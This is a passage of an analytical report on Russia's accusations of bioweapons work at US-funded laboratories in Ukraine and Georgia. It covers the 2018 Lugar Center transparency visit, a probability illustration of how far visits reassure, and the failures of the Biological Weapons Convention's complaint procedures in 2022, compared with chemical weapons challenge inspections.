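Russia's claim that the Ukrainian military benefited is better supported. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency states in a fact sheet that it gave Ukraine's defence ministry three mobile diagnostic laboratories to improve disease surveillance in the armed forces. But Russia exaggerated the ministry's role. In its questions to the United States, Russia mentioned defence ministry laboratories in four cities and, separately, 30 Ukrainian laboratories in 14 places that took part in Pentagon-funded work. In the Russian foreign ministry's paper, all 30 belong to the Ukrainian defence ministry. Armies need to know which diseases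 their soldiers have, so giving laboratories to a military is not by itself a sign of weapons work.

Russia's papers also quote memos by the Kherson branch of Ukraine's own security service, which they variously date to 2015, 2016 and 2017. The officers warned that the Pentagon's contractor, Black & Veatch, was seeking control over laboratories that studied germs usable in weapons, and that foreign specialists could become familiar with Ukraine's "strategic developments". These were genuine worries about sovereignty, but the officers did not report weapons work. In one memo they also warned that somebody might use the data to accuse Ukraine of developing biological weapons on its territory.

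Russia presented the destruction of pathogens in February 2022 as the clearest sign of guilt. In March its defence ministry published records from laboratories in Kharkiv and Poltava, according to Russian reports reproduced by SSPC (2023). Kirillov said the Ukrainian health ministry had ordered the destruction on 24 February, the day of the invasion, and that part of the stock had gone to the United States. Zanders attributes the destruction to World Health Organization advice meant to prevent mishandling by untrained soldiers and damage from attacks.

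The order's timing doesn't show which account is true, because scientists would destroy a secret weapon or ordinary dangerous cultures as an army approached. The lists of what they destroyed are more informative, and Russians criticized the accusations based on them. The Intercept reported that Eugene Lewitin, the biologist whose letter more than 800 colleagues endorsed, went through the list that Russian media had published and found that it "contains not a single particularly dangerous strain", only strains common in microbiological and epidemiological laboratories.

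Lewitin's reading refutes the accusation only for the strains on the published list. Kirillov said that five Kyiv laboratories had worked with anthrax, tularaemia, brucellosis and cholera, among other germs. The Odesa inspection shows that some of these existed elsewhere in Ukraine. Destroying the cultures also weakened Ukraine's defence against the accusation, because nobody can now check whether anyone had altered them.

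### What other governments and the UN concluded

American and Ukrainian experts answered the charges in person at Geneva in September 2022. The State Department's spokesman, Price (2022), announced in *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* that the experts had "strongly refuted" the charges. Governments that took no part in the projects are better judges, though few of those that gave detailed reasons were neutral about the war.

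Norway gave one of the most specific readings of the documents. Its deputy ambassador, Heimerback (2022), said in *SC*, her statement after the Council vote on 2 November, that her government had reviewed the annexes "meticulously" and found mostly Russia's own assertions, interpretations and conclusions. She said the underlying documents strongly suggested that the cooperation had a legitimate, peaceful purpose. Norway belongs to NATO and supports Ukraine, so its view was predictable. But any reader can check its distinction between the documents and Russia's commentary on them, and that distinction holds up well for the ethics form, the drone enquiry and the agreement.

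Lentzos records that Switzerland, which is not in NATO, found the Russian conclusions "neither convincing nor credible". Global Affairs Canada (2022), the Canadian foreign ministry, accused Russia of having to "manufacture and misrepresent dozens of other aspects" of the cooperation to support its main charge. Canada had its own interest, because a similar campaign had targeted it in 2011 over a joint project with Kyrgyzstan. The Bioweapons Disinformation Monitor, in its brief *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), noted before the September sessions that no independent expert or news organisation had found signs of anything but peaceful work in the Russian evidence. Even the eight governments that thought Russia's questions deserved answers did not say that the papers showed a weapons programme.

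Many delegates also relied on the UN's disarmament office, sometimes overstating what it had told them. *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine* (Global Issues, 2022) reports that its deputy head, Adedeji Ebo, told the Council on 27 October that, as in March, the UN knew of no weapons programme there and had no mandate or capacity to investigate. He offered the office's support if the Council opened an investigation. Mexico's delegate then argued that the Council needed credible evidence before investigating and that Ebo's office had none. Requiring evidence first is a defensible view of the treaty, but the office's lack of evidence proves little, because it had not been able to investigate. Its statements mean that nothing in the declarations and other information reaching the UN pointed to a weapons programme.

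No neutral team has inspected the Ukrainian sites. The judgement that the dossier shows no bulk quantities, aerosol experiments or working means of delivery is based on papers that Russia chose, some of them hard to read. When Russia first sent its questions to Washington in June 2022, the Americans replied that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable" and asked for better copies, which Russia refused to send.

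Physical evidence would be hard to recover now. Ukraine's delegate told the Council that Kyiv had repeatedly asked Russia about the location and condition of biological materials from laboratories in occupied territory and had received no answer. Zanders points out that investigators could not have relied on anything Russia handed over, since no neutral party had tracked who held it, and nobody could guarantee that the sites were untouched. Investigators would also have needed Ukraine's permission to enter the sites, and Russian forces controlled access to those in occupied areas.

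## Would more openness have settled the matter?

Foreign experts spent two days inside Georgia's Lugar Center on 14 and 15 November 2018, six weeks after Kirillov accused it of killing 73 people. The 22 visitors toured the site and questioned its staff. No neutral team has inspected the Ukrainian laboratories, so this visit is the best available test of whether the accused governments could have ended the dispute by letting outsiders in.

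### Two days at the Lugar Center

In July 2018, several weeks before Giorgadze's news conference in Moscow, Georgia invited all members of the BWC to a transparency visit, a voluntary tour by foreign experts who make no formal finding on compliance. Germany offered to pay the travel costs. France, Germany, Morocco and the Benelux countries had already hosted similar exercises. Georgia and Germany told the treaty's other members afterwards, in *Building Confidence through Transparency* (2018), that such visits are "no substitute for verification".

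Nineteen of the visitors were experts and diplomats from 17 countries, including Chile, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Mali, Uganda, Britain and Germany. The other three came from the European Union's diplomatic service, the treaty's Geneva office and King's College London. Filippa Lentzos of King's wrote an independent report that gives the fullest account of the two days. The United States, whose army unit worked in the building, also sent a representative. An accused government therefore helped judge its own case, although the rules required the team to record any disagreement among its members.

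When the visit began, Lentzos counted four or five television cameras and more than a dozen journalists, including at least one Russian channel. Most of the team had not expected so many. Georgia's deputy foreign minister told the room that the visit was a "tool to counter false media propaganda". When the hosts invited questions at the opening session, nobody asked any, since many of the officials could not speak with the press in the room. Georgia had let journalists in to look open, but their presence made the event look like part of a media campaign.

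The visitors then handed in their phones and laptops and heard an hour-long briefing on the centre's budget, staff, projects and strain collection. In the afternoon they split into two groups and walked through every level 2 laboratory, the ordinary working level below high containment. They could speak privately with staff, request formal interviews, submit written questions and ask to see paper and electronic records. Lentzos saw at least half a dozen requests for records such as operating procedures, sample intake forms and biosafety committee minutes. The hosts also showed them the laundry, the roof and an animal suite that was not being used for animals.

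Both groups also entered the American army unit's laboratory. Its staff described studies of unexplained fevers in the South Caucasus, antibiotic resistance in bacteria from patients, HIV, respiratory infections among Georgian personnel, and the distribution of mosquitoes, sand flies and ticks. They gave the visitors copies of their slides and said the unit did no classified work there.

On the second morning, four visitors went into the high-containment suite. Only people with certified experience in such a laboratory could enter, and the team chose the four itself. They spent three hours there and saw every room while escorts explained how the centre tracks its strains. The rest of the team examined the incinerator, the water tanks, the warehouses and the administrative building, including the American unit's offices.

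The hosts kept some control. Escorts went everywhere with the visitors, who could not bring cameras. The visitors could ask the escorts to take photographs, but the hosts kept the pictures, and the team could attach only a list of them to its report. The rules also let staff refuse access case by case, for reasons such as national security, privacy, unpublished results or work in progress, if they explained why and offered an alternative. Lentzos records no refusal, and by the end the team was confident that it had seen the whole site. However, the team's listed methods did not include taking samples, so it could not check that the tubes' contents matched their labels.

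The visitors wrote their report with no hosts in the room. It is only 11 paragraphs long, but drafting it took nearly three hours because they knew governments would use it politically. They differed over emphasis and wording but not substance. They found that the floor space, staff numbers and types of germ matched Georgia's yearly declaration, and that all the equipment they saw suited the centre's stated purposes. They had "observed nothing that was inconsistent with prophylactic, protective and other peaceful purposes".

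That falls short of a finding that the centre did no weapons work. The hosts had almost four months to prepare, and a two-day tour cannot rule out work that was paused or done elsewhere. The team also did not examine the most serious charge, which concerned patients. Checking it required reading medical files, as BBC journalists had done. Neither the team's report nor Lentzos's mentions the 73 deaths.

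Lentzos called the visit exemplary but thought the hosts could improve several things. The visitors met one another and received their briefing papers only the day before, which left little time to prepare or agree on roles. The hosts had taken care not to identify their own staff, but television and social media showed the visitors' faces. She worried more that formal interviews, written questions and requests for photographs and map coordinates made an invited tour look like an inspection.

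Some people mistook the visit for an official inspection. *Russia Dusts Off Conspiracy Theories about Georgia's Lugar Center Laboratory* (2020), from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, called it "a routine United Nations inspection". *Russia grills NATO, US for supporting Georgia* (2018), from the Georgian news site Agenda.ge, attributed it to experts from the World Health Organization. Both articles defended the centre but overstated the visitors' authority. Dropping the formal methods, as Lentzos suggested, would have made the mistake less likely but also made the visit less informative.

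### Russia's refusal and its own terms

Russia declined an invitation to the Georgian exercise. Civil.ge's *Russian military press bio-warfare claims, refuse to visit “suspect” Tbilisi facility*, a Georgian report from October 2018, quotes Russia's foreign ministry calling it "a propaganda seminar". Espona (2024), in *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives*, a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, cites a diplomatic note in which Russia complained that one of these exercises created "an illusion of legitimacy and transparency". She does not name the exercise, but the note is dated 10 October 2018, so it was almost certainly the Georgian one. Russia had therefore dismissed the result five weeks before the visitors arrived.

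A week after the visit, foreign ministry spokeswoman Zakharova said that neither Washington nor Tbilisi had yet clarified what the centre did. According to TASS's *Russia expects US, Georgia to clarify Lugar Center's activities*, she said the only official document with favourable conclusions was an unsigned statement on the centre's website, which named no experts. She added that the guests had apparently not thought to ask why an American army unit was there or what research it did.

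Her remark about the research was wrong, since the visitors had been into the unit's laboratory and had come away with its slides. Her complaint about names was fair at the time but soon became much weaker. On 4 December Lentzos and the team leader, Kathryn Tham Bee Lin of Malaysia's defence ministry, reported on the visit at a public event in Geneva, where Russia was among the countries that commented. By then the paper from Georgia and Germany had listed the 17 countries. About a week later, according to Agenda.ge, the Russian foreign ministry was still dismissing a "superficial report" by "anonymous international experts". Most of the visitors were still unnamed, but the ministry could have questioned the two who had been named.

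In 2019 Russia asked for a visit of its own. TASS reports that in May 2020 the Russian ministry complained that Georgia had not answered a June 2019 note about the terms. According to The Messenger, a Georgian newspaper, the same statement described the 2018 programme as too shallow for an objective assessment. The Georgian Foreign Ministry replied in its *Comment by the MFA of Georgia* that Georgia would host another multinational visit that included Russian experts, but not a visit by Russia alone. The comment did not mention the unanswered note. Georgia's claim to openness would have been stronger if it had replied to Russia a year earlier.

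Russia then set out its conditions. *Russian MFA*, from the Georgian broadcaster 1TV, reports that Russia wanted its experts to enter all the laboratories, including those under American control, and to see every document they requested. Xinhua's *Moscow says visit to US-funded disease lab in Georgia* (2020) adds that Russia wanted no other country to take part. TASS's *Georgia to allow Russian experts in Lugar lab* quotes the reply of Amiran Gamkrelidze, who runs Georgia's disease control agency, that Russians would come "the way representatives of other nations come".

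The 2018 visitors had already been given much of the access that Russia asked for, including entry to the American rooms. Russia also demanded every document, which went beyond the 2018 rules, but an honest accuser might well do the same. Excluding other countries is harder to justify. Neutral witnesses would have strengthened the case if Russian experts had found something incriminating, and without them only Georgia could have contradicted a false claim. Russia may have feared that experts from countries friendly to the United States would outnumber its own on a mixed team, but under the 2018 rules the report would have included any Russian dissent.

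The charges have continued since. In September 2026 the Strategic Culture Foundation, a Russian outlet, claimed that the Americans did not intend to wind down their military biological presence in Georgia. It said the Pentagon needed genetic material from the populations of target countries to create ethnic and racial weapons.

### How much a clean visit can change

A calculation helps to explain why the visit did so little to calm the dispute. Its figures are invented and are not estimates for the Lugar Center.

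Suppose a diplomat from a country with no stake in the quarrel thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a laboratory is doing secret weapons work. An honest accuser accuses the laboratory 90 per cent of the time if the work exists and 5 per cent of the time, by mistake, if it does not. A bad-faith accuser ignores the evidence and accuses the laboratory 90 per cent of the time either way. The diplomat thinks she is equally likely to be hearing from either kind of accuser.

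Of 1,000 such laboratories, 50 would be doing weapons work, and accusers would charge about 45 of them. Half of the 950 innocent laboratories would face honest accusers, who would wrongly charge about 24, and the other half would face bad-faith accusers, who would charge about 427. Of the 496 accused laboratories, 45 would be guilty, so an accusation raises the diplomat's estimate of guilt from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

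Visitors then tour every accused laboratory. An innocent laboratory gets a clean report 98 per cent of the time. A guilty one gets a clean report 60 per cent of the time, because its staff can hide things before an announced visit and most of what remains has a peaceful explanation. About 442 innocent and 27 guilty laboratories pass, so about 6 per cent of those that pass are guilty, and the diplomat's estimate has changed little.

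The result depends heavily on what she thinks of the accuser.

| Diplomat's view of the accuser | Chance of weapons work after the accusation | Chance after a clean visit as well |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be honest or in bad faith | 9% | 6% |
| Certainly in bad faith | 5% | 3% |
| Certainly honest | 49% | 37% |

If the diplomat knows that the accuser is in bad faith, the accusation changes nothing, and a clean visit helps the accused a little. If she knows that the accuser is honest, a clean visit still leaves her seriously worried. A short, escorted tour is therefore least adequate when the accusation is most credible. A more thorough visit would help much more. If a guilty laboratory could pass only 10 per cent of the time, a clean report would lower the uncertain diplomat's estimate of guilt from 9 per cent to 1, and that of the diplomat who trusts the accuser from 49 per cent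 to 9. So the Russian complaint that the 2018 programme was shallow has some merit, whatever its motive.

The accusation should also change the diplomat's view of the accuser. In the example, 450 of the 496 charges come from accusers in bad faith, because most laboratories are innocent and these accusers readily charge innocent ones. She began by thinking good and bad faith equally likely, and should now put the probability of bad faith at about 91 per cent.

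A visit does not change what a bad-faith accuser says, since by definition it makes its charge whatever the visitors report. The calculation cannot show that Russia is such an accuser. The evidence for that is Russia's conduct, such as condemning the visit in advance and repeating the complaint about anonymous experts after hearing from two of them by name.

### Whom the visit could persuade

Openness can persuade only third parties, meaning governments, scientists and members of the public who have not made up their minds. Georgia seems to have understood this. Its officials publicly called for Russian experts to join the team, but they filled it with people from other countries, and the German money made it easier for poorer governments to send somebody.

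There is some evidence that this worked. Colombia, Iraq, Malaysia and Mali, none of which had an obvious stake in the quarrel, joined Britain, the United States and three other European governments in co-sponsoring the paper that presented the results. It probably also helped that a Malaysian official led the team and drafted its report, since Moscow could more easily have dismissed an American or a German. Eight of the visiting governments, including Kazakhstan's, did not co-sponsor the paper, though their representatives had agreed to the visitors' report.

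The governments that most needed persuading stayed away. UNIDIR's participant list shows that Russia attended none of the six exercises held between 2013 and 2022, and that China sent experts to the French and Moroccan ones but not to Georgia's. None of the eight states that supported Russia's request for answers at the September 2022 consultative meeting had visited the Lugar Center. A visit might not have changed their minds, because friendly governments are more likely to accept an invitation and the dispute in 2022 was mostly about Ukraine. The governments that visited and approved may likewise have been friendly already. Surveying them before and after the visit would have helped, but there is no sign that anyone did so. Espona also found it unclear whether the benefits of these exercises last.

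Other governments besides Russia have criticised voluntary visits. Espona quotes Iran's warning that they "may create a false sense of assurance", and Cuba has doubted their value because they are completely voluntary. One government told researchers at Johns Hopkins University that the assurance was largely an illusion, because the host controls access to buildings, staff and information. RIAC, the Moscow think tank, wants "genuine, rather than selective, transparency" from the most powerful states. China says voluntary measures should help, not hinder, a binding verification protocol.

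The objection about control is generally right, which is why 60 per cent of guilty laboratories pass in the example. It applies less to Georgia's visit than to most, because the team saw the whole site. It applies more to the Kyrgyz exercise of 2022, where a planned visit to a city laboratory never took place.

After the presentation in Geneva, Russia, China, the United States, Britain and Sweden commented on how visits should be conducted. Lentzos lists the main points without saying which country made them. They included the concern that visits without a robust method could produce politically motivated conclusions, and the question of whether visitors should take samples. Espona suggests that governments agree in advance on templates covering the focus of a visit, the information that hosts must reveal and a geographically balanced choice of experts. If a template existed before any dispute,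 hosts would find it harder to arrange a tour to suit themselves, and accusers would find it harder to claim that they had.

Think Global Health, an American health policy website, praised the material that the accused governments presented at the 2022 consultative meeting as "a playbook" for handling legitimate concerns. A government with a legitimate concern would want that material, but a bad-faith accuser would ignore it or search it for something to quote.

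### Published material as new evidence for an accuser

Openness can therefore also help accusers, because a list of germs, a budget or a project title that reassures one reader can strike another as evidence of weapons work. Russia's 2022 dossier reused many public documents. Within a day of the American release of June 2026, Sputnik's *US’ Biolab Network Used to Target Enemies Worldwide* (2026) presented it as a "bombshell confirmation" of everything that Russia's military had said about the Ukrainian laboratories, although the slides contained no evidence of weapons work.

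The visit in Georgia also produced material of this kind. The American unit's slides mentioned a survey of mosquitoes, sand flies and ticks. In May 2020, according to The Messenger, the Russian foreign ministry alleged research at the centre on insects as carriers of especially dangerous germs. The slides may not have prompted the allegation, since Kirillov had talked about infected insects before the visit. But someone could easily use the survey to support such an allegation by leaving out its purpose, which was to learn which species live in Georgia and where.

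The Georgian record gives several reasons to doubt that a government should respond by publishing less. Accusers can obtain papers that were kept private. Giorgadze said his 2018 files came from friends in Georgia. IDFI's *Russian Information Warfare against the Lugar Laboratory* (2020), from a Georgian organisation that campaigns for freedom of information, reports a cyberattack from abroad on the health ministry. The attackers wanted the Lugar Center's documents, among others, and some of the genuine papers they took later appeared on a foreign website. Stolen papers also look more sinister than published ones, because readers assume that somebody wanted to hide them.

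Published papers are easier to defend because anyone can compare the accuser's version with the original. Journalists did this with the bat project Kirillov cited. If the proposal had been secret, readers would have had to choose between two governments' accounts of it. But an accuser does not need documents, and can make a claim about ethnic weapons without a real budget or strain list to support it.

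The benefit of publishing depends on what is published and how. A bare list of germs does the most harm, because a reader who does not know what a diagnostic laboratory keeps will assume the worst. Adding the number of tubes, the reason for keeping each strain and the number of samples tested makes the list much harder to misuse. The briefing at the Lugar Center gave visitors many of these details, but the rules of the visit made their findings confidential, apart from the summary that Georgia distributed. Some things should stay private, including patients' names and weak points in a building's security. Whether to publish the visitors' names was harder to decide. Lentzos was uneasy about how much the cameras had exposed the team, and some members may have had good reasons to avoid attention. But publishing the names of those who agreed would have done little harm and would have answered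 Zakharova's best objection.

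## Can treaty complaint procedures cope with an accuser in bad faith?

If visits and published budgets have not settled a suspicion, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) can consult one another under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Russia did both in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine. Neither procedure produced a finding for or against the accused governments. Much of what went wrong would have hampered an honest accuser just as badly.

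### What Articles V and VI leave open

Members can consult privately under Article V, or any member can request a formal consultative meeting open to all members. A review conference adopted the procedure in 1991. Requests go to Britain, Russia and the United States, the treaty's depositaries, which keep its official texts. In 2022, both the accuser, Russia, and one of the accused, the United States, were depositaries.

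The article doesn't say how a meeting should test evidence or whether it has to reach a conclusion. Members decide by consensus, so the accuser and the accused can each block a finding they oppose. Zanders's blog post *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (Arms Control Law, 2022) calls this a fundamental flaw in the design. If both governments are determined, a meeting will almost certainly end without agreement whatever the evidence, so the lack of agreement reveals very little about who is right.

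Article VI is even vaguer. It does not specify who should investigate, what they may inspect, how long they have, or what the Council should do with their report. Adedeji Ebo of the UN's disarmament office told the Council in October 2022 that the treaty's members had never worked out any of this. The Council would therefore have to negotiate the rules before it could investigate, while its members were already arguing about the case.

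Any of the Council's five permanent members can also veto a substantive decision. Governments drafting the BWC considered asking the five to give up the veto for investigations of alleged breaches, but the idea failed. Russia, China or the United States can therefore block Council action on a well-founded complaint against itself or a close ally.

The UN Charter offers a partial remedy by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully. Council members followed this rule about a dozen times between 1946 and 1960 and have mostly ignored it since.

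### Cuba's charge of 1997

Before 2022, members had held only one formal consultative meeting, in August 1997. Cuba had accused the United States of deliberately spreading *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops, over the island. Its main evidence was that the crew of a Cuban airliner had seen an American crop-dusting aircraft release a mist in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to make his aircraft easier to see.

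The members reached no consensus on whether the charge had merit, and Cuba did not take the matter to the Security Council. The dispute faded without a verdict, so the United States was never cleared and anyone who wanted to believe Cuba could go on doing so. The members did not improve the procedure in the 25 years before somebody used it again.

### From the first accusation to the September meeting

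Russia announced on 6 March 2022 that it had found evidence of a military biological programme in Ukraine. It took the matter to formal meetings of the Security Council on 11 March, 18 March and 13 May. According to Security Council Report, Russia also raised it under "any other business" on 22 March and organised an informal meeting on 6 April. None of these discussions led to a decision. Russia did not send the United States and Ukraine its questions under Article V until 13 June, more than three months after the public accusation.

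An honest accuser would more naturally have asked the accused governments for an explanation before going to the Council. Russia could reply that it was at war with one of them and on very bad terms with the other, and that the Council was the quickest place to raise an urgent danger. But its conduct after 13 June is harder to excuse. A government that wants a document explained has every reason to supply a readable copy, yet Russia refused the American request for readable copies of its documents, and on 29 June it asked for a formal consultative meeting.

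Article V did not oblige Russia to provide legible documents or say where they came from. Requiring both before a meeting can start would add almost no work for an honest accuser, and it would have let the accused prepare better answers. The United States sent a longer written reply on 22 August, complaining that Russia had supplied assertions and misdescribed documents instead of factual questions.

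The meeting ran from 5 to 9 September in Geneva. Eighty-nine members attended, and 42 countries made national statements. The final report recorded that the members had reached no consensus on the outcome. Russia and seven of its supporters then sponsored the closing statement that described Russia's questions as unresolved.

Both sides could claim some success. The American ambassador later told the Council that an "overwhelming number" of the members that spoke had considered Russia's points unsubstantiated and conclusively addressed, and Arms Control Law gives a similar account. In their statements, however, a large, mainly Western group rejected the charges outright, while a group of almost the same size, including Brazil, Chile, Indonesia and South Africa, was more cautious. It is safer to say that very few governments supported Russia than that nearly all rejected its case.

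The meeting was still useful because it put detailed American and Ukrainian answers on the record, and Britain presented its own technical analysis of the Russian evidence. Brazil, India and Norway all mentioned the September discussions when they explained their votes in the Council two months later. But the meeting could not settle the dispute, partly because, as Zanders points out, Russia kept adding new allegations, so the accused could never answer them all. The lack of consensus also gave Russia grounds for its next step, since it could now say it had tried Article V without success.

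### The complaint and the vote of 2 November

On 24 October Russia lodged the first complaint ever made under Article VI, along with a draft resolution for the Security Council. The draft would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members, which included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The commission was to report by 30 November, in time for the BWC's review conference.

*Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States* (Quinn, 2022) noted that Russia's draft did not explain how the commission would work. The draft did not say who would chair the commission or whether anyone would visit a laboratory. The only hint of a visit came from Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador, who spoke on 27 October of "dispatching" a commission. In talks on 26 and 31 October, some Council members asked for a precise mandate, structure and rules, because this investigation would set a precedent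 for later ones. Russia put the draft to a vote unchanged.

Zanders suggests that Russia may have refused because negotiating the rules would have delayed the report beyond the review conference. That would fit a government that cared more about having something to present at the conference than about finding out what had happened in the laboratories, but also one that expected to lose and saw no point in bargaining.

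The Council voted on 2 November. China and Russia voted for the draft, France, Britain and the United States voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained. The draft failed because it needed nine votes in favour.

The ten did not all abstain for the same reason. Norway thought the complaint was in bad faith, and its delegate objected that the government that had lodged it had also written the draft resolution. She said that abstaining, rather than voting against the draft, would avoid a negative precedent and protect "future good-faith requests under article VI".

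Mexico's delegate considered it unrealistic to set up a commission, investigate and write a report with recommendations within 28 days, according to the UN Security Council's meeting record, *Threats to international peace and security* (2022). He also said that no state could be "judge and jury" on a commission that claimed to be independent, so Russia should not have a seat on it. He named only Russia, because it was a party to the war, but the objection applies equally to the United States, which was one of the accused. As a better model, he cited the inspection commission that the Council created for Iraq in 1999 with a very detailed mandate.

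India expressed no view on the evidence. In its explanation of its vote, *UNSC resolution invoking Article VI of the BWC* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2022), India said that members should deal with such matters through consultation and cooperation under the treaty. It warned against undermining peaceful biological work and called for a legally binding protocol with a verification mechanism that would treat all members alike. This position let India avoid offending Moscow or Washington, but it also matched India's long-standing demand for a protocol.

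The other abstainers mostly took positions between Norway's and India's. The United Arab Emirates wanted the Council to agree broadly on what should trigger an investigation and how it should proceed. Ghana said that a formal investigation required a compelling initial case, but also that only further assessment by the relevant institutions could settle the facts about Ukraine's programmes. Kenya wanted any investigation to be run by a UN secretariat that all parties trusted. On 27 October Gabon had called for an independent inquiry, but it abstained and did not explain its vote.

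Zanders sees a common strategy in the ten abstentions, because together they made it impossible for the draft to reach nine votes, whatever the permanent members did. Albania's delegate gave this view some support by welcoming the ten members' shared position. But their reasons differed so much that they may have agreed only on how to vote.

The American ambassador overstated the result in saying after the vote that nobody was "buying" Russia's story except China. The Council never decided whether the accusation was true. Thirteen of its 15 members declined to support an investigation, but only three voted against one. Several of the others objected to the commission, the timetable or the lack of agreed rules, and those objections would have counted against an honest complaint written in the same way.

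### Whether anybody cast a veto

The three votes against the draft came from permanent members, which raised the question of whether they had vetoed it. Under the UN Charter, procedural matters pass with any nine votes, but all other matters are also subject to a veto by any permanent member. If the Council may treat creating an investigative commission as procedural, a permanent member accused of making biological weapons could not stop an inquiry on its own.

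Arms Control Law argues that the vote was procedural. When a veto defeats a draft, the Council's president normally announces that it failed because a permanent member voted against it. Ghana's ambassador, who was presiding, said instead that the draft had "failed to obtain the required number of votes". The blog post also notes that Russia had asked the Council to consider its draft resolution, whereas Article VI requires a request to consider the complaint itself. On this view, the Council never considered the substance of the complaint and only decided not to set up a commission.

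The president's wording is weak evidence, though. Security Council Report, which described the draft as a substantive matter, explained before the meeting that a permanent member's negative vote does not count as a veto if a draft lacks the nine votes it needs. The president would therefore have used the same words if the matter had been substantive. Lawyers generally regard a Council decision to investigate a dispute as substantive, partly because an investigation can lead to stronger measures.

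The vote probably set no precedent on whether an accused permanent member could block an investigation that nine other members wanted, so a future complainant would face uncertainty. If the vote was substantive and concerned the peaceful settlement of a dispute, Russia and the United States arguably both had a duty to abstain. Neither did, and no member raised the rule when the Council voted. The draft would have failed even if both had abstained, because only China would then have supported it, and France and Britain would still have opposed it.

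### The damage to the review conference

The BWC's members held their Ninth Review Conference in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022. Review conferences normally go through the treaty article by article and record what members have agreed about each one. The Geneva meeting was the obvious place to discuss the first use of Article VI, and Mexico, among others, had told Russia to raise its concerns there.

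Russia blocked the conference's final document from mentioning the September meeting, the Council's vote or the results of either. As a result, Zanders writes, the treaty received no formal review of its operation, and members barely agreed on a programme of work for the years until the next conference. According to the CBW Events report on the final document, Russia also announced that it was forming a regional group with itself as the only member.

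Because the review was lost, members could not record any shared understanding of how to handle the next complaint. They therefore have no more agreement than they had before Russia's complaint on the standard of evidence, the choice of investigators, or how a complainant that sits on the Council should behave.

But the laboratories were not the only cause of the conference's troubles. Russia had blocked agreement at the review conference of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in August 2022, where the main quarrel was about the war and a nuclear power plant. The BWC conference did end in consensus. Its president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, called it a collective achievement "against all odds" in his farewell remarks in August 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. He said it had ended a 21-year deadlock by putting verification back on the agenda.

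Russia continued to use the consensus rule to obstruct business. Members held no substantive discussions at their annual meetings in 2023 and 2024, CBW Events (2025) reported. In December 2025 Russia blocked adoption of the agenda, and the members' meeting lasted one day instead of the planned three.

### How the chemical weapons treaty deals with abuse

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, was written with bad-faith accusations in mind. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, in which inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit any site in another member's territory at short notice. The accused member has no right to refuse. But members have a duty to avoid unfounded requests, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection that it considers "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty.

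| | Biological complaint to the Security Council | Chemical challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| How an investigation starts | Nine of 15 members must vote for it, with no veto if the matter is substantive | A member requests it, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours |
| Effect of an abstention | Helps to stop the investigation | Helps the inspection go ahead |
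| Accuser and accused | Both vote if they sit on the Council | Neither takes part in the decision to stop it |
| Investigators | The Council must agree on them each time | A standing inspectorate |
| Abuse | No rule | The Executive Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right and can consider making it pay some of the cost |

The most important difference is how an investigation starts. In 2022, ten abstentions were enough to defeat Russia's draft. If the chemical treaty's Executive Council had split in the same proportions over a request to inspect the Ukrainian laboratories, only a fifth of its members would have voted to stop the inspection, and it would have gone ahead. Governments would probably have voted differently if they had known that abstaining meant letting the inspection happen. Even so, stopping an inspection takes 31 of 41 votes, so the Council would block only absurd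 requests. A large power with a few allies and several cautious neighbours could keep the Council from blocking its request.

A filter that lets some bad-faith requests through may be the right balance. One strict enough to stop them all would also stop some honest requests, since the evidence for a secret weapons programme is usually incomplete. The drafters accepted that a few innocent laboratories might have to admit inspectors. Inspectors with a right of entry could have counted the tubes in Odesa and taken samples, which nobody did in 2022. Their findings would have given undecided governments much more evidence than the Council's debate did.

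Such inspections would not persuade a determined accuser. Zanders notes that Russia, Iran and China rejected the findings of OPCW investigators in Syria and accused other members of politicising their work. An inspection in Ukraine in 2022 would also have needed both Kyiv's consent and a way through Russian lines, which no rule could guarantee. In March 1988 a UN team could not reach Halabja, the Iraqi Kurdish town that Iraqi forces had attacked with chemical weapons, although Iran controlled much of the area.

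Fast inspections would also help less with germs than with chemicals. Chemical weapons production leaves bulky equipment and lasting traces, whereas a laboratory can sterilise a culture in an hour and regrow it later from a single hidden tube. Inspectors would have to rely more on records, equipment and interviews, which take judgement to interpret and can be disputed.

Making the accuser pay for the inspection looks like a weak penalty, since the cost would matter little to a government that is paying for a war. The review for abuse could matter more, because if the Executive Council concluded that a member had abused the right to an inspection, governments that distrusted both sides would have an official judgement on the accuser. The BWC has no such review. Even in September 2022, when few governments supported Russia, the meeting had no means of recording that Russia had asked its questions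 in bad faith.

Nobody knows how well the filter or the penalty would work. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the Executive Council never had to use either. The safeguards may have deterred false requests, but members with honest suspicions made no requests either, perhaps because they feared losing in public or provoking a retaliatory request.

Zanders has proposed changes to the BWC that would not need an inspectorate. He doubts that excluding the accuser and the accused from the decision would be enough to make Article V work, and suggests a qualified majority vote whose result members would be expected to accept. He concedes that such a vote would express a collective opinion rather than establish a fact. Governments vote with their allies, so a guilty country with many allies might win.

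He also wants a rule against basing an Article VI complaint on evidence that another formal body has already found inconclusive or insufficient. This would be harder to apply to Russia's case than it sounds, because the September meeting reached no consensus and so made no formal finding on the evidence. A strict rule could also block an honest complainant whose documents had failed to persuade a divided meeting. It would be fairer to require the complainant to answer each explanation the accused had already given. Russia would then have had to explain why it still doubted each American reply, and other governments could have judged its reasons.

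### Where reform of the treaty stands

The working group that the 2022 conference set up has seven topics, including confidence-building, national laws and "measures on compliance and verification" (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). Complaints are not a separate topic and would come under compliance and verification.

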